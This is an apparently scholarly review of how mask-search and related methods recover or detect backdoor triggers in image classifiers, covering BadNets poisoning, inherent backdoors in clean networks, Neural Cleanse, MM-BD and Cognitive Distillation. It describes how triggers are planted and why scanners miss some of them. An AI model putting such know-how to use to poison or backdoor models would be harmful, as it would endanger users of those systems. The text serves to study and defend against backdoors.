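Another experiment avoids the loss by moving the canvas before the search begins. Suppose the search starts again on a photograph shifted 32 pixels to the left. If the network responds the same way at every position, the pattern should follow the acorn to the left. If the network has learned to respond to one place, the search should keep choosing pixels there even though they now show something else. A white canvas can't be used for this test because it looks the same after a shift. However, repeating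 the white-canvas search with a different set of background photographs each time would show whether the shapes stay in place or move.

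## Testing the method on planted patterns

A backdoored network can be used to test a mask search because its planted trigger is known. No one knows in advance what an ordinary ResNet-50 has learned about ships, so there is no correct ship pattern to check the search against.

### The planted-trigger experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after altering 10% of the data with BadNets, a simple, early backdoor attack that Gu and others described in 2017. They used three trigger designs, all with "airplane" as the target class. They then searched for airplane patterns on white canvases and photographs, keeping only 1% of the pixels, or about 10. They trained some of the networks with data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and mirrors the training images.

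Without augmentation, the recovered patterns closely matched the true triggers in shape and position. With augmentation, the search still found a pattern similar to the trigger, but its shape and position had changed.

The shift may come from the network rather than the search. Augmentation moves and mirrors a trigger along with the rest of the picture, so the network probably learned a looser version of what the researchers planted. One could check which caused the shift by pasting the original trigger at both the planted and the recovered position and comparing how often it works at each.

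Zhao and colleagues present the matches as pictures, although they are easy to measure when the trigger is known. Suppose the trigger is a square of 3 by 3 pixels and the pattern has 10 pixels, in an image of 1024. If the two were placed at random, they would share 9 × 10 / 1024, or about 0.09 pixels on average, so even a few shared pixels would be strong evidence of a match. A pattern that reproduced the square perfectly, but one pixel too low and one too far right, would share only four of its nine pixels, so the measurement should record the distance as well as the overlap.

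Some patterns from networks trained without augmentation also contained trigger-like shapes in other places. Zhao and colleagues suggest the network may have learned similar patterns from natural images. But the threshold always keeps 1% of the pixels, even if the trigger needs fewer, and filters that respond to the trigger will respond to similar pixels elsewhere. Running the same search on a clean network would show whether these shapes appear without a backdoor.

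The researchers also planted backdoors for each of the ten classes in turn. On average, the 1% patterns were highly predictive on the backdoored networks, whereas patterns of the same size on clean networks had a mean predictive power of only 0.028. The search was the same in both cases, so the method doesn't produce small, powerful patterns on its own.

When these small, powerful patterns fail to transfer to clean networks, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoored networks have learned something unnatural. This test needs a clean network for the same task. As Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MM-BD*, someone who has a clean network can use it instead of the suspicious one.

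A backdoor may also hide what the network has learned about the class. Once the trigger makes "airplane" almost certain, other pixels can barely increase the network's confidence. A 5% pattern could then consist of the trigger and about 40 pixels with very little effect, even if the network recognises real airplanes well.

### What finding a trigger validates

Triggers are unusually easy to find. If 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain the trigger, it appears in 5,000 images, as many as show airplanes. Without augmentation, the trigger has the same pixels in the same place every time, while the airplanes differ in shape, colour, angle and background.

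The experiment therefore shows that the search can find a small, strong, fixed pattern if the network has learned one. It doesn't show that the search accurately depicts features that vary between photographs or spread faintly over many pixels, as most evidence for "airplane" probably does. Zhao and colleagues say that the method's effectiveness on more complex triggers needs further study.

The white canvas limits the result here too, because it can't supply a trigger's black or red pixels. The method can find the right place and outline without finding the complete trigger.

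Planted patterns could still directly test the claim that networks learn shapes. Researchers would need one network with a planted outline and another with a planted texture that covers most of the picture, both varying from image to image as natural features do. If the 5% patterns showed outlines for both networks, the outlines would have to come from the method. If they showed an outline for the first network and pieces of texture for the second, the shapes found for ordinary classes would be much more convincing evidence for the claim.

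### Whether clean networks have backdoors too

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that networks trained on clean data may have "backdoors", because anyone can paste a class pattern onto other images to change the prediction. They concede that this would succeed less often than the best backdoor attacks.

Whether such a pattern counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give four conditions. The network must be accurate on normal images. Adding the trigger must make it output the target class. The same trigger must work on most images, and it must not change what people think the image shows. The second and third conditions together require that

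$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)), y_t)\big] \le \tau$$

where $g$ adds the trigger to an image $x$, $y_t$ is the target class, $L$ is the classification loss, and $\tau$ is a small threshold.

A typical 5% pattern does poorly on this measure. It fails to convert about 44% of CIFAR-10 images. On each of those, the target class has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least 0.69. The average loss over all images is therefore at least 0.30, which is not small, although Tao and colleagues don't fix a value for $\tau$.

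The requirement about people creates a larger problem, because Zhao and colleagues also say that the patterns show the shapes of objects. A pattern is harder to call a backdoor the more it looks like its class. If a pattern looks like an acorn, pasting it onto a photograph of a teapot gives a picture of a teapot and an acorn. "Acorn" is then one of two defensible answers for the network to output, and a person looking at the picture might give the same one.

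Tao and colleagues have much stronger evidence that clean networks contain backdoors. They examined 54 image and language models from trusted sources and found 315 of what they call inherent backdoors, at least one in every model. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made a clean VGG16 classify 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images as the target class. The table compares this patch with the mask-search patterns.

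| Clean network | Method | Share of picture | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Mask search | 1% | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Mask search | 1% | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Mask search | 10% | 0.65 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Optimised patch | 0.9% | 0.94 |

The networks differ, and the patch is a single example that Tao and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, while the other rows are averages over classes. Still, the contrast is very large, most likely because a mask search can only use the pixels in its canvas, whereas an optimised patch can have any colours.

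This contradicts the statement by Zhao and colleagues that patterns of 1% are not predictive unless the network has learned a backdoor trigger. The statement holds for the patterns their search found on clean networks, but not for small patterns in general. Finding a small, powerful patch therefore doesn't show that an attacker planted it. The fixed canvas may help in detecting planted backdoors, since a search that misses most inherent backdoors will raise fewer false alarms. But the same search would be a bad way to check whether a network is safe to use, because an attacker can exploit an inherent backdoor just as well as a planted one.

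Tao and colleagues attribute inherent backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's architecture and the training procedure. They distinguish these backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which allow only small changes to pixel values. The distinction between the two kinds of attack is fair, but it doesn't mean that the patch depicts anything.

### Optimising the colours as well

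Neural Cleanse, which another group published in 2019, is a detection method that optimises the mask and the pattern together. For each class $y$, it looks for a small patch that sends clean images $x$ to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta} \; -\log f_y\big((1 - m) * x + m * \delta\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

Here $\delta$ contains the patch's colours. This loss would be essentially the basic loss of Zhao and colleagues if $\delta$ were fixed to a canvas, and is essentially the loss of their learned-canvas experiment when $\delta$ is free.

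The method compares mask sizes across classes to decide whether a network has a backdoor. Suppose that nine CIFAR-10 classes need masks whose values sum to between 40 and 70, but "airplane" needs only 9. A trigger for "airplane" would explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues instead fix the size of the pattern and compare how well it works.

They say that earlier attempts, including Neural Cleanse, couldn't reliably reveal triggers, but they don't test Neural Cleanse on their own backdoored networks. That test would be useful because the two searches have opposite weaknesses. Because Neural Cleanse is free to choose colours, it can reproduce a red or black trigger, but it can also find patches like the one in the clean VGG16. If several classes have such patches, a planted trigger may not stand out by its size. This freedom also seems to make Neural Cleanse a poor way to visualise ordinary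 classes, since the learned-canvas patterns had no meaningful shape on ImageNet.

Comparing sizes works less well for inherent backdoors than for planted ones. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 inherent backdoors in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, an earlier version of the study of inherent backdoors. Those scanners are designed to find planted triggers, so this test was outside their intended use.

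Planted triggers can also go undetected. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods have to assume how the attacker adds the trigger. A search for an opaque patch may miss a trigger that changes every pixel slightly, and some methods fail if the trigger works only on images from a few classes. Most methods also need clean images.

The alternative Wang and colleagues propose, *MM-BD*, doesn't try to recover the trigger. It starts from several random images and changes each one to maximise the gap between a class's logit and the highest logit of any other class:

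$$\max_x \Big[ S_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} S_k(x) \Big]$$

The method keeps the largest gap it finds for each class and checks whether one class stands out. It needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the kind of trigger. Wang and colleagues report better detection than many recent methods on four datasets. (Detection with little data remains a topic of research, as in *DeBackdoor* (2025).)

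This method uses activation maximisation but discards the optimised image. The image may be meaningless static, but the size of the gap can still show that something is wrong with the class. Detecting a backdoor and showing what the trigger looks like are separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Finding the trigger in a single image

Two of the researchers behind the class patterns, Ma and Bailey, later worked on a method that starts with one image and looks for the smallest part of it that explains the network's output. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, call it Cognitive Distillation. It solves

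$$\min_m \; \|f(x) - f(x_{cp})\|_1 + \alpha \|m\|_1 + \beta\, TV(m), \qquad x_{cp} = m * x + (1 - m) * \delta$$

where $f$ gives either the logits or the activations of a late layer, $TV$ is the total-variation penalty, and $\delta$ is a random colour that changes at every step. The changing colour makes it harder for the fill itself to count as evidence for a class, which is a risk with a fixed black or white background.

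This search has no target class, unlike Zhao and colleagues' class-wise search. It is designed to preserve the network's whole output for a given image, and it can reveal a trigger only if that image contains one. The class-wise search can find a trigger without a triggered image, which helps someone who has downloaded a suspicious network but never seen an attack on it.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-18 networks with 11 backdoors. For clean images, the masks were large and covered the main object. For the three backdoors triggered by small patches or scattered pixels, the masks revealed the trigger. The other eight triggers covered the entire image, but the masks for them were small, sparse and away from the object.

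The researchers then cut these eight triggers in the training data down to the parts the masks had kept, about 40% of the image. Networks trained on the reduced triggers responded to the original ones about as reliably as before, so the parts the masks dropped were largely unnecessary for learning the backdoor.

Researchers know which trigger they planted, but the network may have learned only part of it, so the full trigger may not be the right answer for a search to recover. If a search recovers a third of the trigger, it may have missed the rest, or it may have found the only part that affects the network. Pasting the recovered and missing parts separately onto clean images would help distinguish these cases.

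Huang and colleagues suggest that networks learn backdoors so easily because the link between a trigger and its label is much simpler than that between natural images and their labels. Zhao and colleagues instead say that backdoors succeed with few altered images because networks can memorise a single predictive pattern for a whole class. Huang's simpler explanation seems better, because a network can learn that a fixed square means "airplane" whether it represents ordinary airplanes by one pattern or by hundreds.

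Images with triggers need smaller masks, so the sum of the mask values can also be used to detect them. Huang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image has a smaller mask than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Over 12 backdoors, the version that uses logits averaged 96.45% on training images and 94.90% on test images. The best of the five older methods averaged 84.62% and 82.51%, although another of them, STRIP, did better on the CIFAR-10 BadNets trigger.

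An AUROC of 96% can still mean many false alarms, because triggered images are rare. In these experiments, 5% of the images had triggers, which would be 2,500 out of 50,000. A threshold that caught 90% of those and flagged 10% of the clean ones would flag 2,250 triggered images and 4,750 clean ones.

The averages also come mostly from CIFAR-10, which accounts for 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained all the networks without data augmentation because augmentation can weaken the attacks. Zhao and colleagues also got their clearest triggers without it, so both studies provide less evidence about networks trained with augmentation.

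Small masks don't always come from a backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 facial attributes on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and selected the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for each. They then measured how much more common every other attribute was in that selection:

$$s(j,i) = \frac{P_{ij} - P_j}{\max(P_j,\, 1 - P_j)}$$

Here $P_j$ is the share of all images that have attribute $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of images selected for attribute $i$ that have attribute $j$. If 15% of all images show blond hair but 90% of the selected ones do, the score is 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.88.

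For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup were the most predictive attributes, matching a known bias in the dataset. The classifier apparently relied on these cues as a shortcut, much as it might on a trigger, although nobody had planted them. A mask search for one of these classes could return a patch of blond hair, much as Fong and Vedaldi's returned a spoon for "chocolate sauce".

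### Whether people can recognise the trigger

A recovered pattern helps us understand a network only if someone who doesn't already know the trigger can identify it from the pattern. Zhao and colleagues compared their patterns with triggers they had planted themselves, and knowing the trigger makes it easy to see a resemblance.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses a more demanding test, a benchmark of 12 planted triggers of three types that scores methods by how much they help people discover the triggers. The researchers tested nine methods that synthesise images of a network's features, two of them new. These did better than methods that highlight the important parts of existing images, but the researchers concluded that the synthesis methods still had "much room for improvement".

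This result suggests that people may also struggle to interpret class patterns. Each planted trigger was a specific feature that the network had learned to treat as decisive, yet people found it hard to identify from many of the synthesised images. The features a network uses for "ship" are likely to be more varied and harder to name. Giving mask-search patterns from the same 12 backdoors to people who don't know the triggers would show whether a fixed canvas makes the task easier or removes colours they would need.
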